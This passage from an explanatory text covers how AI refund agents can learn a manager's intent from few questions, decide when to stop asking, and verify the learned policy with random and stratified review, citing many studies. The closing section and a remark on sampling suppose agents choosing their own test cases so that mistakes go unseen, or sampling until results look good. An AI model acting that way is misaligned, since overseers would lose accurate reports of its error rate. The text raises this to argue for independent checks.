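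The 2,400 answers in the table far exceed the 14.5 that were enough at a slip rate of 20% because the agnostic bound allows for errors placed where they make the best reading hardest to identify. Random slips are easier to handle, since they leave the right reading ahead by 80 to 20 on every disputed case. A missing rule can produce errors close to the worst case that the bound allows for.

Perfectly steady answers don't necessarily reduce the number of cases needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) covers a principal who always gives the same answer to the same case but follows a rule outside the list. If any two readings disagree on at most K distinct cases, a learner can memorise answers, and the number of random cases it needs grows like K^(1/3)/ε instead of 1/ε². With K = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is 1,000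 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors. Without such a limit, steady answers don't reduce the number in general, because the learner keeps meeting disputed cases it hasn't seen. The refund agents can apply the same idea by storing each answer with its case and reusing it when an identical case returns, even if the reading they favour gives a different answer.

The most efficient solution is to add the missing rule to the list. Once the agents consider that price might matter, they can identify the manager's rule from two answers, one about a cheap order and one about an expensive order, both with long records. No method of choosing among the eight original readings does nearly as well.

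Agents can repeat a surprising case to learn whether to look for a missing rule. If the principal slipped, the same wrong answer should return only 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the slip rate. If the principal has a rule the agents haven't thought of, the answer should return 80% to 94% of the time. A repeated answer therefore favours a missing rule by 4 to 1 at the higher slip rate and by almost 16 to 1 at the lower one. The agents should then ask for a reason, since they won't learn which feature they overlooked from further verdicts.

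### When choosing cases stops helping

The theory compares the best possible procedures. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary methods on simulated people who broke the usual assumptions. Each simulated person compared up to 50 pairs of cases, each described by 3 to 15 features. One active method, BALD, maximised EIG, and the other picked the pair closest to the current estimate of the dividing line. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to the answers, tested it on 1,000 new pairs, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people per set-up.

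| What the simulated person did | Result compared with random pairs |
|---|---|
| Changed preferences once, with 5 features | BALD often moved ahead within 10 to 20 further comparisons; the closest-pair method recovered more slowly |
| Changed preferences after 20 or 30 comparisons, with 10 features | Both methods often matched random choice or lost to it |
| Decided by if-then rules | BALD was slightly better with many features; both methods matched or lost with few |
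| Responded to a few combinations of features | Both methods could win |
| Used many features that the learner couldn't see | The advantage shrank or disappeared |
| Slipped more on close pairs | BALD won even with heavy noise; the closest-pair method won only with light noise |
| Weighed the features differently each time | Both methods mostly matched random choice |

Active learning was most clearly worse than asking about random pairs when the person's preference changed late. All the methods still had the old answers in their data, but the active methods had also used those answers to decide what to ask next.

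The last two rows both involve noise, but the results differ because the noise enters at different points. If it enters after the principal has scored the two options, a wider gap between the scores makes the right answer more likely, and a good method can look for wide gaps. If the principal's weights themselves vary, making two orders more different also increases the effect of that variation. The 32-claim order in the earlier example would then be much less useful, because the principal's weight on claims would change from one answer to the next, and the 32 claims would multiply the effect of each change.

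These results all come from simulations, and the researchers say studies with real people are still needed. The retailer, with three open questions and perhaps a dozen answers, is also in a better position than most of the simulated learners. The results still favour keeping a few random orders among the queries and including combinations of features, such as claims and price, from the start. Keswani and colleagues suggest allowing such combinations by default, with a penalty that removes them if the answers don't support them.

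### When the questions change the principal's mind

Psychologists have long found that people in unfamiliar situations partly form their preferences by making choices, whereas everything so far assumes the principal's intent exists before the questions begin. In an earlier kidney study, which Keswani and colleagues cite, participants were asked to make 60 choices a day in up to ten sessions. The weight many of them gave to each feature varied significantly from session to session.

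Shreya Shankar and colleagues called a related effect "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched practitioners grade language model outputs. People needed criteria in order to grade, but grading led them to revise their criteria, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* later treated discovering criteria in this way as useful.

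The refund agents' choice of cases may therefore influence what they are trying to measure. A manager who starts with three customers who look dishonest may begin to see every long claims record as suspicious, while one who starts with customers of a depot that loses parcels may see the same records as a sign of bad service. If every principal gets the same cases in the same order, the agents can't detect this influence. They can shuffle the order and compare answers if there are several principals. If there is only one, they can repeat an early question at the end, although a changed answer could be an ordinary slip.

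The 2025 kidney study found signs of several kinds of change. Participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 55 people with unsteady answers but stable models kept weighing many features in roughly the same way. The 153 whose answers and models were both unsteady kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, and a model's predictions for them generally got worse as time passed after training.

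Keswani and colleagues point out that even the simplest pattern, in which people use fewer features in their later answers, has two explanations. People may have worked out what matters to them, in which case the agents should follow the later answers. Or they may be tired and ignoring information they would normally consider, in which case the earlier answers are better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

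This uncertainty supports two views of an early answer that the principal later contradicts.

If the principal's answers change because they were still learning what the decision involved, the early answers are errors and the later ones are closer to what they want. The agents should then treat the first few cases as practice, or give those answers less weight, and ask about the same cases again at the end. Keswani and colleagues suggest both discarding initial answers and favouring recent ones. But discarding three answers out of twelve wastes a quarter of the principal's effort, and favouring recent answers gives the most weight to those from the end of a session, when the principal may be paying the least attention.

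**Earlier answers can be legitimate even if the manager later changes them.** The manager may have had good reasons to refund repeat claimants in March and equally good reasons to stop in June. In that case, the March refunds were correct when the agents made them, and the old record doesn't need fixing. The agents also shouldn't silently replace the earlier answer with the later one, especially if their own selection of cases caused the change. They ask again to find out whether the policy has changed and, if so, from what date.

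The order of the answers gives some evidence of whether the principal changed their mind or just slipped. Suppose the agents ask about repeat claimants five times and get refund, refund, refuse, refuse, refuse. If the principal slips 20% of the time, this order is about five times as likely after one lasting change of mind as with a fixed view. A sequence that alternates between refund and refuse fits both explanations equally well. But five answers to one question are a lot to ask for, and they still wouldn't show whether the change came from reflection, fatigue or the cases themselves.

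Asking the principal directly takes fewer cases. The agents first show a new case on the same question without mentioning the earlier answer, because a reminder would encourage the principal to repeat it. If the verdicts conflict, the agents show both cases together and ask whether something separates them, whether one answer was a mistake, or whether the policy has changed. If a difference between the cases explains the conflict, the agents add a reading to the list. If one answer was a mistake, they correct it. If the policy has changed, they keep both answers with their dates and apply the new one from then on. A principal who can't say needs more time, and the agents should send such orders to a person until the principal decides.

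## Deciding when to stop asking

When the principal sometimes slips, the agents are never completely certain, and one more answer could always make them slightly surer. They therefore need a rule for when to stop. They can ask a fixed number of questions, or stop when the remaining uncertainty reaches a target, when the next answer would teach too little, or when it is worth less than the attention it costs. Starting from eight equally likely readings, the refund agents would show different cases depending on the rule:

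| Stopping rule | Example setting | Cases the agents show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Three questions | C, A and D |
| Target for uncertainty | At most 1 bit left | Any two of A, C and D |
| Floor on expected information gain (EIG) | At least 0.5 bits | A, C and D |
| Floor on expected predictive information gain (EPIG) | At least 10% of the first question's score | C and A |
| Price per question | 50 wrong decisions | C and A, plus D if mistakes on business accounts cost 100 times as much |

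A fixed number of questions is easy to announce in advance and protects the principal's attention. The theoretical minimum, three answers for eight readings, is a sensible starting point. But asking five questions would waste two here, and three would be far too few for the policy with 128 readings.

Stopping at a target level of uncertainty adapts the number of questions to the problem, but it may not account for what the remaining uncertainty is about. The agents have 1 bit of uncertainty left whether they get answers to A and D or to C and A. In the first case they expect 400 wrong decisions a week, because the promised date is still unresolved, and in the second only five.

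The agents can avoid this by setting the target in terms of decisions. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) sets such a target for a user who compares options in pairs to find the best one. The system stops when there is at most a 10% chance that its recommendation is more than 5% worse than the best option. The refund agents could stop when there is at most a 10% chance that their reading is wrong on more than 1% of decisions. They meet this condition after C and A.

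Such a probability stays valid even though earlier answers influenced which questions the agents asked and when they stopped, because Bayes' rule uses only the answers themselves. But it depends on the assumed error rate. In simulations with very noisy answers, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's system exceeded the permitted loss in up to 9.5% of the runs that met its target. When they assumed less noise at the start, the figure rose to about 17%.

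With a floor on EIG, the agents ask about D, because it is worth a full bit however few orders depend on it. EPIG accounts for the number of orders, so A easily clears the 10% floor, but D scores only about 1% as much as C and the agents skip it. They would skip D even if mistakes on business accounts were very expensive, because EPIG ignores costs. If business accounts were the only open question, D would have the first score, and the agents would ask about it to prevent five mistakes a week.

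### Putting a price on the principal's attention

The remaining rule compares the value of information with a price per question, c. Dong and colleagues write it as:

Net value of question q = VoI(q) − c

The agents ask the question with the highest net value and stop when no question has a positive one. Suppose the retailer considers one question as costly as 50 wrong decisions, and the agents count only one week's orders:

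1. C prevents 400 wrong decisions on average, for a net value of 350, so the agents ask about it.
2. A prevents 250, for a net value of 200, so they ask about it too.
3. D prevents five, for a net value of −45, so they stop.

The total expected loss is 105, with 5 from five wrong decisions and 100 from two questions. Asking about D as well would raise it to 150. If any mistake on a business account counts as much as 100 ordinary ones, asking about D prevents a loss of 500, and the agents should ask about it first. Stopping after C and A would then bring the total to 600, while asking all three questions would still bring it to 150.

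A rough estimate of how many wrong decisions a question must prevent to be worth asking is enough. With ordinary stakes, any number between 5 and 250 leads to the same two questions. How long the answers will stay in use matters more. The answer about D prevents five mistakes every week, which is enough to justify the question if the policy lasts ten weeks. A retailer that expects to keep its policy for a year should therefore ask about D even at ordinary stakes.

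*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) applies this longer view to web agents. An agent booking a hotel may ask which airplane seat the user prefers because a later task could involve a flight. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking from the agent's calculation, it asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net score fell. However, the agent estimated the value of questions poorly, with a correlation of only 0.215 between predicted and actual value.

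Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) studies agents that acquire software tools and shows that setting a minimum score for each tool works well only when the tools cost about the same. Otherwise, the agent has to compare value per unit of cost. Suppose the manager had to look up old carrier announcements to judge C, and this took ten times as long as judging an ordinary case. Over one week's orders, C would have to prevent 500 wrong decisions to justify that time but would prevent only 400, so the agents should ask about A and skip C.

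Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience effort. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, refusal rates were lower later in a session, so later questions should probably carry a larger penalty. A builder can approximate this by capping the number of questions. Before stopping, the agents should also check whether two more answers together would justify their combined penalty, since a pair of unclear cases can be informative even if neither is useful alone.

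### Returns from further questions with simulated users

In their animal and diagnosis tasks, Dong and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the number of questions. GPT-4.1 had to choose among 100 animals or 15 diseases, and a simulated user answered its questions.

| Questions | Correct animals | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% |
| 15 | 77% | Not tested |
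| 20 | 87% | Not tested |

In the animal game, each further block of five questions added less than the one before, with gains of 36, 17 and 10 percentage points. When the model used value of information with a small penalty per question, it asked about 12 questions per animal and was right 76% of the time. For diseases, it asked about 8 questions each and was right 78% of the time.

One example from each task shows the effect of the tenfold higher reward for a correct diagnosis. When the model stopped at 90% confidence, it gave a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. Using value of information to decide when to stop, it asked 13 questions and diagnosed the disease correctly. In the animal game, the model using value of information stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly at 55% confidence, while the confidence rule required 17 questions. The researchers chose these examples to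 illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how often it helps.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also found that later questions added little. Fifteen options can form 105 pairs. After 45 comparisons, their system found the best option in 86%, 75% and 65% of simulations with low, medium and high noise. After all 105, the figures were 86%, 76% and 68%. Their stopping rule saved 11–36% of the comparisons allowed after the starting set, but 30–72% of runs reached the cap without meeting the target. The system reports why it stopped. The refund agents should do the same, because an agent shouldn't be more confident just because it has run out of questions.

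Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, tested whether models could uncover preferences that a user hadn't mentioned. GPT-4o played users with one to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food when asking for restaurants in Mumbai. The model under test could ask up to ten questions and wrote a new reply after each answer. A second copy of GPT-4o ended the conversation once a reply satisfied every preference. These are the averages over five topics, with failures counted as ten turns:

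| Model | One hidden preference | Three hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85% success, 4.0 turns | 73% success, 5.7 turns |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85%, 3.9 turns | 63%, 6.1 turns |
| Mistral-7B | 81%, 4.1 turns | 61%, 5.7 turns |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78%, 4.5 turns | 52%, 7.1 turns |

The topic mattered more than the model. With three preferences, success was 87–93% for medical care and 17–50% for shopping. The models are small by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But the turn counts make these models look better than they should, because the judge knew the hidden preferences and stopped each conversation at the first success. A real agent has to decide for itself when it has asked enough. Other models also found that the judge followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

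In the most common errors, the models learned a preference but didn't apply it later in the conversation, or applied it only partly in the reply. More questions wouldn't have fixed these errors. For the refund agents, this is another reason to store each answer and have ordinary code apply it.

Tsaknakis and colleagues also ran a summarisation task in which the user saw a draft after every turn and could comment on it instead of answering the question. Success rose from 64–80% to 80–100%, with little change in the number of turns. They consider this unrealistic for everyday use, because people rarely stay so engaged or know their own preferences so well. GPT-4o also had a written list of the preferences it was supposed to reveal. Still, before asking another question, the refund agents could show the manager a few planned decisions and invite corrections.

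### When there is no decision to improve

Weighing a question's benefit against the burden of asking it is harder in a journalist's interview or an oral history, where nobody knows in advance how the answers will be used. De Lima and Yang (2026) point out in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* that expected information gain (EIG) can't substitute for a measure of that benefit. A recruiter benefits much more from learning whether a candidate will relocate than whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea, even if each answer gives one bit of information.

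One study tested which questions 11 open-weight models favor when asked to learn a person's views on controversial topics. At each step, a model scored seven possible views by how likely it was to say "Yes" when asked whether the view was worth pursuing. The simulation then asked about the highest-scoring view, and a coin flip decided whether the respondent held it. After 100 steps, Phi-4-mini had covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B had covered 45, compared with 33 for random choice. The choice of model therefore strongly affected whether an interview covered many topics or explored fewer in depth, although nobody had asked for either. Because the answers were random, the study can't show which approach would reveal more about a real person's views.

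Its results on repetition matter for any stopping rule based on a model's own scores. The researchers told the models that repeated information was less valuable and showed them the earlier answers. Qwen2.5-14B then selected 4% of the candidate views that resembled one already confirmed, compared with 21% when it couldn't see those answers. Qwen2.5-7B selected about 28% either way. Without the instruction about repetition, even the larger model barely lowered its scores for repeats. An agent like that could keep finding questions "worth pursuing" and never score them low enough to stop. The refund agents don't have this problem because they calculate gains from the readings, so a duplicate case scores zero.

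### Returns measured on real people's answers

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested their method on the recorded answers of real survey respondents. VISTA infers a person's values as follows:

1. A network trained on other respondents converts the person's answers into 32 numbers, each with a margin of uncertainty.
2. For every remaining question, the system estimates the EPIG, which here measures what the answer would teach about the person's answers to other questions.
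3. It asks the question with the highest score and updates the 32 numbers.
4. It stops when the best remaining score falls below a set fraction of the first one. The researchers chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents.

Another network uses the 32 numbers to adjust the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3-8B, so that the model answers as this person would. The main test used 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. The table shows the benefit VISTA got from fewer questions as a share of the benefit from a person's full set of answers.

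| Questions asked | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 70.1% |
| 8.1 on average, using the stopping rule | 93.5% |
| All 131 | 100% |

Judging from the reported figures, though, the full benefit was only about three percentage points of accuracy, so the last 123 questions together added about a fifth of a point. In a separate test with all available answers, the adjusted language model predicted 64.9% of a person's other answers, compared with 63.3% when it used an average profile. The language model lost information that the questions had obtained. The 32 numbers were much more useful to a simpler predictor that used them directly, which was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 72.7% for an average profile.

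Returns came more slowly on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about their opinions and general beliefs about the world. VISTA stopped after about 8 of 33 questions, having gained 62.5% of the full benefit. When simulated users compared meals, it stopped after an average of 14.7 comparisons out of a maximum of 20.

Xu and colleagues also tried computerised adaptive testing, an older method that places each person on a single scale and picks the question that best locates them on it. It stops when the standard error, a measure of uncertainty about the person's position, falls below a threshold. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after 6.7 questions at the usual threshold, but it obtained no more than 42% of the full benefit at any threshold. Religion, politics and trust probably don't fit on one scale, so a precise estimate of a person's position could still be a poor predictor of their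 other answers. On PrimeX, the standard error never got close to the threshold, so the method used almost its whole budget of ten questions.

These tests used real answers, but nobody answered the questions in the order the system chose. So the tests can't show whether people would answer differently or be more attentive in a short adaptive interview.

### Borrowing from other people's answers

VISTA needs few questions partly because it has already learned which answers tend to go together. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) helps explain why this matters, using a model in which asking about one preference carries the same penalty as guessing one wrongly. If every preference were an independent coin flip, each question would add one penalty and prevent only half of one on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the answer also improves enough of the other guesses.

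*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned such links from other users' complete profiles. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The system could ask a simulated user five questions, the same limit as in BED-LLM's film test, and then predicted all 15 preferences it tracked. Replies based on its predictions scored 80.8% for agreement with the user's preferences, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by trial and error. The trial-and-error system also needed 2.5 to 15 times as many questions. Most of the improvement came from the learned links. Adapting the questions to each user's answers saved only about one more question.

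The refund agents could use answers from other retailers in the same way. Suppose 95% of managers who count lateness from the promised date also refund customers with many earlier claims, and 95% of those who accept the carrier's revised date refuse such customers. The answer to C then nearly determines the answer to A. Asking about A would prevent only 25 wrong decisions a week (5% of 500), which is too few to justify the question, so the agents would stop after one question instead of two.

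For one manager in twenty, however, the agents would make 500 wrong decisions a week without ever asking. The average is only 25 because the other 19 managers have no such errors. Bose and colleagues similarly point out that replies written for the average user fail anyone whose preferences are unusual.

Xu and colleagues found the same weakness with real answers. On PrimeX, 38% of people's answers differed from the majority's. Even with all the available evidence about a person, the adjusted language model correctly predicted only 24% of those answers, compared with about 87% of the answers that matched the majority. On the World Values Survey, it correctly predicted 41% of minority answers and about 74% of majority answers. Personalisation raised accuracy on minority answers by 11 points on PrimeX and 6 points on the World Values Survey, but from a very low level.

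Xu and colleagues suggest checking how well a person's answers fit the usual pattern and asking more questions when they don't. This can't protect a manager who has answered only one question, because one answer can't show a departure from the pattern. Before stopping, the agents should rescore the remaining questions with equal probabilities, the same check that guards against a language model's overconfidence. A then turns out to be worth asking about after all. With only two linked questions, this check leads the agents to ask both, so the prior saves no questions. With fifteen, they could check the two or three that affect the most decisions and still ask far fewer questions than without the prior.

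## Checking the result on decisions nobody selected

When the agents stop asking questions, they have an interpretation of what the principal wants that fits the principal's answers. The retailer still doesn't know how well that interpretation fits the 10,000 refund decisions the agents make each week, and checking this usually takes far more answers than the agents needed to form it.

Binary search locates a limit to within 1% of orders in seven answers, assuming the principal has only one limit. If the principal also refuses all made-to-order furniture, the agents could get the same seven answers and wrongly report the same accuracy. A check on random decisions doesn't depend on any assumption about what the principal wants.

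### What a clean run supports

Suppose the agents' reading is wrong on a share p of decisions. A random decision matches the principal's verdict with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all match with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

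| Claim about the error | Clean random decisions it takes | Principal's time at a minute each | Answers that locate a single limit this precisely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 1 hour | 5 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 5 hours | 7 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 10 |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who report no complications use the rule for series of more than 30 patients. For a shorter series of n cases, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Twelve clean answers would therefore support only an upper bound of about 22%, even if the agents had drawn the cases at random.

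A reading that meets the target can still fail the check. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 random orders without a mismatch. Supporting "under 1%" takes 473 orders with one mismatch and 628 with two. The retailer should choose the sample size and the number of mismatches it will allow before the check begins, because an agent that can keep sampling until the figures look good will often succeed. If the agents change the reading to fit a mismatch, they need a new sample, since the old one helped shape the new reading.

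The principal's slips also produce mismatches. At a slip rate of 6%, a perfect reading would look wrong on about 18 of 299 orders. The principal probably slips much less often on routine orders, but the agents should still show each mismatch again before counting it. They should mix in some orders that matched, so that a second showing doesn't reveal a disagreement.

The upper bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, the child had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. With the paper's best estimate of the rate, the chance was 5.3%, so the "conservative" figure made the disorder look less likely. The retailer would make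 a similar mistake if it compared the agents' upper bound of 1% with its staff's average error of 0.5% and concluded that the staff were better.

Winkler and colleagues also show that prior knowledge can greatly lower the bound. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the bound falls to 0.11% if doctors already expect the new agent to be about as safe as the old one. The refund agents shouldn't use this shortcut, because their prior knowledge comes from the same list of readings that the check is meant to test.

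### Gains that the agents cannot certify

A learner can also find a good reading long before it can verify that the reading is good, even when its list contains the right reading and every answer is reliable. In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008) separate two counts that earlier theory had often treated as one. The true sample complexity is the number of answers the learner needs to reach a good reading, whether or not it can tell that the reading is good. The verifiable sample complexity is the number it needs to give both a good reading and a valid bound on that reading's error.

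Their main example carries over to refunds. Suppose the principal refunds every late order, except perhaps those in one price range. The agents start by assuming there are no exceptions, ask about random orders until the principal refuses one, and then find the edges of the range by binary search. If the range covers 10% of orders, they need about 10 questions on average to find it and about 15 more to find its edges. If no such range exists, their assumption is right before they ask anything, but they can't yet tell this principal from one whose exception they haven't found. To show that no range covers 1% of orders or more, they need answers about roughly 100 evenly spaced orders, or 299 random ones.

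Balcan and colleagues prove that this gap is widespread. For any set of readings with a finite VC dimension, and any mix of cases, some active learner eventually needs far fewer answers than a passive one. The number it needs grows more slowly than 1/ε for every possible intent, whereas proving the result correct can take on the order of 1/ε answers. The point at which the saving begins depends on the intent. For example, a price range covering 0.2% of orders takes about 500 random questions to find, and the agents don't know in advance that they face such a range. The retailer should therefore budget for learning and checking separately.

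### Why the chosen cases cannot be the check

The agents already have answers to A, C and D, but their accuracy on these three is a poor guide to their accuracy on the other decisions. Before each answer, their prediction had a 50% chance of being wrong, whereas a reading picked at random from the eight would be wrong on only 655 of the 10,000 orders on average, or 6.6%. After the update, the surviving reading fits all three answers by construction, so measuring error on the same cases would give zero.

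Choosing hard cases usually makes a reading look worse than it is, but it can also hide serious mistakes. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example with cases in four groups along a line. The two end groups contain 45% of the cases each, and the two middle groups contain 5% each. A learner that starts with a few random labels will probably see only the large groups. It then queries cases near its estimated boundary, which lies in one of the small groups, and never queries the other. It ends with an error of 5% when 2.5% was possible, and more labels don't help because the learner is confident about the group it has overlooked.

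The standard repair is to choose cases by lottery and keep a record of the odds. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, give every case its own probability p of a query. If the lottery selects the case, its result counts 1/p times:

estimated error = (1/N) × sum of 1/p over the reviewed decisions that were wrong

N is the number of decisions in the pool. A wrong decision adds 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1, whatever p is. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as no p is zero.

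Suppose the agents review 10% of the orders on which the original eight readings disagreed and 1% of the rest:

| Orders | Number | Chance of review | Reviewed | Wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings disagreed | 1,310 | 10% | 131 | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Readings agreed | 8,690 | 1% | 87 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | | 218 | 14 | | 230 |

The simple average is 14 wrong out of 218, or 6.4%. The weighted estimate is 230 out of 10,000, or 2.3%.

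Weighting removes the bias but may not save any work. The estimate of 230 has a standard error of about 105, and the single mistake among the routine orders accounts for nearly 90% of the variance. A simple random sample of 218 orders would have been about as precise. If all 230 mistakes had been among the orders on which the readings disagreed, the standard error would have been about 45. The lottery is more efficient only when the agents have a good idea of where their mistakes are.

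Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* that the recorded odds also let a builder estimate the error of a reading that wasn't on the original list. Answers from a procedure that asks only where its surviving readings disagree don't allow this, because the procedure never had a chance of asking about the other cases.

Correcting the bias matters more for checking than for learning. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a version of the weights for drawing from a fixed pool without repeats, but found that the correction doesn't always produce a better model. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) summarises the reason, which is that overfitting makes the error estimated from training data too low, while selecting hard cases pushes the estimate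 up, so the two biases partly cancel. A check on fresh decisions has no overfitting bias to offset the selection bias.

### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses the same weights to measure a model's error with fewer labels. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the right answer for every case in the pool. The procedure draws cases with a probability proportional to the loss the surrogate predicts, but never below a set minimum. It weights each result and can retrain the surrogate as labels come in. To reach the same precision as random sampling, it needed about a quarter as many labels on the simpler image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100.

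Kossen and colleagues found that choosing test cases by expected information gain, which works well for learning, gave worse estimates than choosing them by predictive entropy. This is because information gain gives little weight to cases like E, where the principal is torn. If many orders resemble E, the agents will disagree with the principal on about half of them, and a check has to count those disagreements.

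Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it, and the surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. Estimation errors were typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling, but the tests covered text classification tasks and used models that are now old.

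In one of Berrada and colleagues' tests, active testing failed because of bad labels. Of the 136 film-review sentences that were most surprising under the tested model, 67% had the wrong label, and active testing worked again once the researchers removed all 136. A principal's careless answers could cause the same failure, so mismatches with large weights are worth rechecking. Berrada and colleagues also estimate the precision of a single test by resampling its weighted results. Their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the estimation error contained the true value 88% of the time.

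In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weighted sampling did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks when the tested models wrote out full answers. This happened because the surrogate was often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model, which gave those questions small sampling probabilities and very large weights, like the one routine refund in the table above.

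Their alternative sorts questions into groups and draws at random within each group:

1. A smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. The method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the ten answers differ in meaning.
3. It gives more labels to groups that are large or that seem to have mixed results, following a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman devised for sample surveys.
4. It averages the results within each group, then weights each average by the group's size.

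This method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. The estimate is unbiased even if the groups are poor, as long as every group gets at least one label. Liu and colleagues tested only questions with a definite answer, so their results apply better to approve-or-refuse decisions than to drafted emails.

All these methods assume that:

- the reading stays fixed during the test;
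- the pool has the same mix of decisions as the agents' real work;
- every decision has a known chance of review, above zero;
- the answers are correct.

In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2022) add that work on active testing usually treats labelling as the main demand on resources and ignores the others. This is reasonable when a manager has to spend time providing the labels and the surrogate needs only computer time.

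Active testing improves an estimate of the average error, but it can't greatly reduce the number of reviews needed to show that the error rate is under 1%. If the agents don't know where their mistakes are, any 100 of the 10,000 orders could be the wrong ones. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, each order needs about a 3% chance of review, which again comes to about 300 reviews. Using fewer requires assuming that some kinds of order are safe.

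### Rare decisions and stratified review

Only ten of the retailer's 10,000 orders come from business accounts, so a random sample of 300 contains 0.3 of them on average and has a 74% chance of containing none. The agents could wrongly refuse all ten and still pass a check for an error rate under 1%, because ten orders are only 0.1% of the total. Reviewing all ten takes about ten minutes.

Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects in small groups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. In that case n is the number of people in the subgroup, so a large trial with few elderly patients supports only a weak claim about the elderly. If the retailer reviews all ten business orders in a week and finds no problems, it knows that week had none, but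 it can claim only "under 26%" for future business orders. If the policy and the reading stay the same, it takes 30 such weeks of full review to support "under 1%".

The retailer can build this into the check with stratified sampling, which means dividing the orders into groups, or strata, and deciding how many to review in each. The table compares two ways of dividing 300 reviews among the groups. Its last two columns show roughly how many wrong decisions could remain in each group, at the 95% level, if the review finds no mismatches.

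| Group | Orders a week | Reviewed: random draw (average) | Reviewed: stratified | Possible mistakes: random | Possible mistakes: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Many earlier claims | 500 | 15 | 60 | 90 | 25 |
| Promised date | 800 | 24 | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Everything else | 8,690 | 261 | 150 | 100 | 170 |

If a mistake on a business account causes 100 times as much loss as any other, the stratified review lowers the worst case from 1,280 units of loss to 225. However, it supports a weaker claim about ordinary orders and no longer supports "under 1%" overall. A retailer that wants both the lower worst case and the "under 1%" claim needs about 300 reviews in the last group alone.

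Neyman's rule would divide the reviews differently, because it is designed to estimate the overall error as precisely as possible, with all mistakes counted equally. To account for stakes, the retailer can multiply each group's share by the cost of a mistake there, and review the whole group if the result exceeds its size. However it divides the reviews, the retailer has to weight each group by its number of orders when estimating the overall error. Otherwise the ten business accounts would make up 3% of the result instead of 0.1%.

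The groups should also be based on facts in the order records, such as the account type or the price, rather than on the agents' own labels, because an agent that misunderstands "abuse" will put some orders in the wrong group. The "everything else" group needs a substantial share of the reviews, since a question nobody has thought of can only turn up there.

### Who should choose the cases

It makes sense for the agents to choose the cases while they are learning, since they know where their interpretations of what the principal wants differ. But if they also choose the cases used to test them, they can leave out the decisions on which the principal would correct them.

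This can happen by honest mistake. If the agents are wrongly certain about long claims records and exclude questions they consider settled from the check, no number of reviews will reveal their 500 wrong decisions a week. A random sample of 59 orders from the full week would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those decisions.

Kossen and colleagues measured a mild form of this problem by using a model's own uncertainty to select its test cases. With an ordinary neural network on clothing images, the resulting estimates were worse than those from random sampling. On CIFAR-100, loss estimates based on another network's uncertainty were too low by orders of magnitude for some of its confident mistakes, while a group of separately trained networks detected most of these mistakes.

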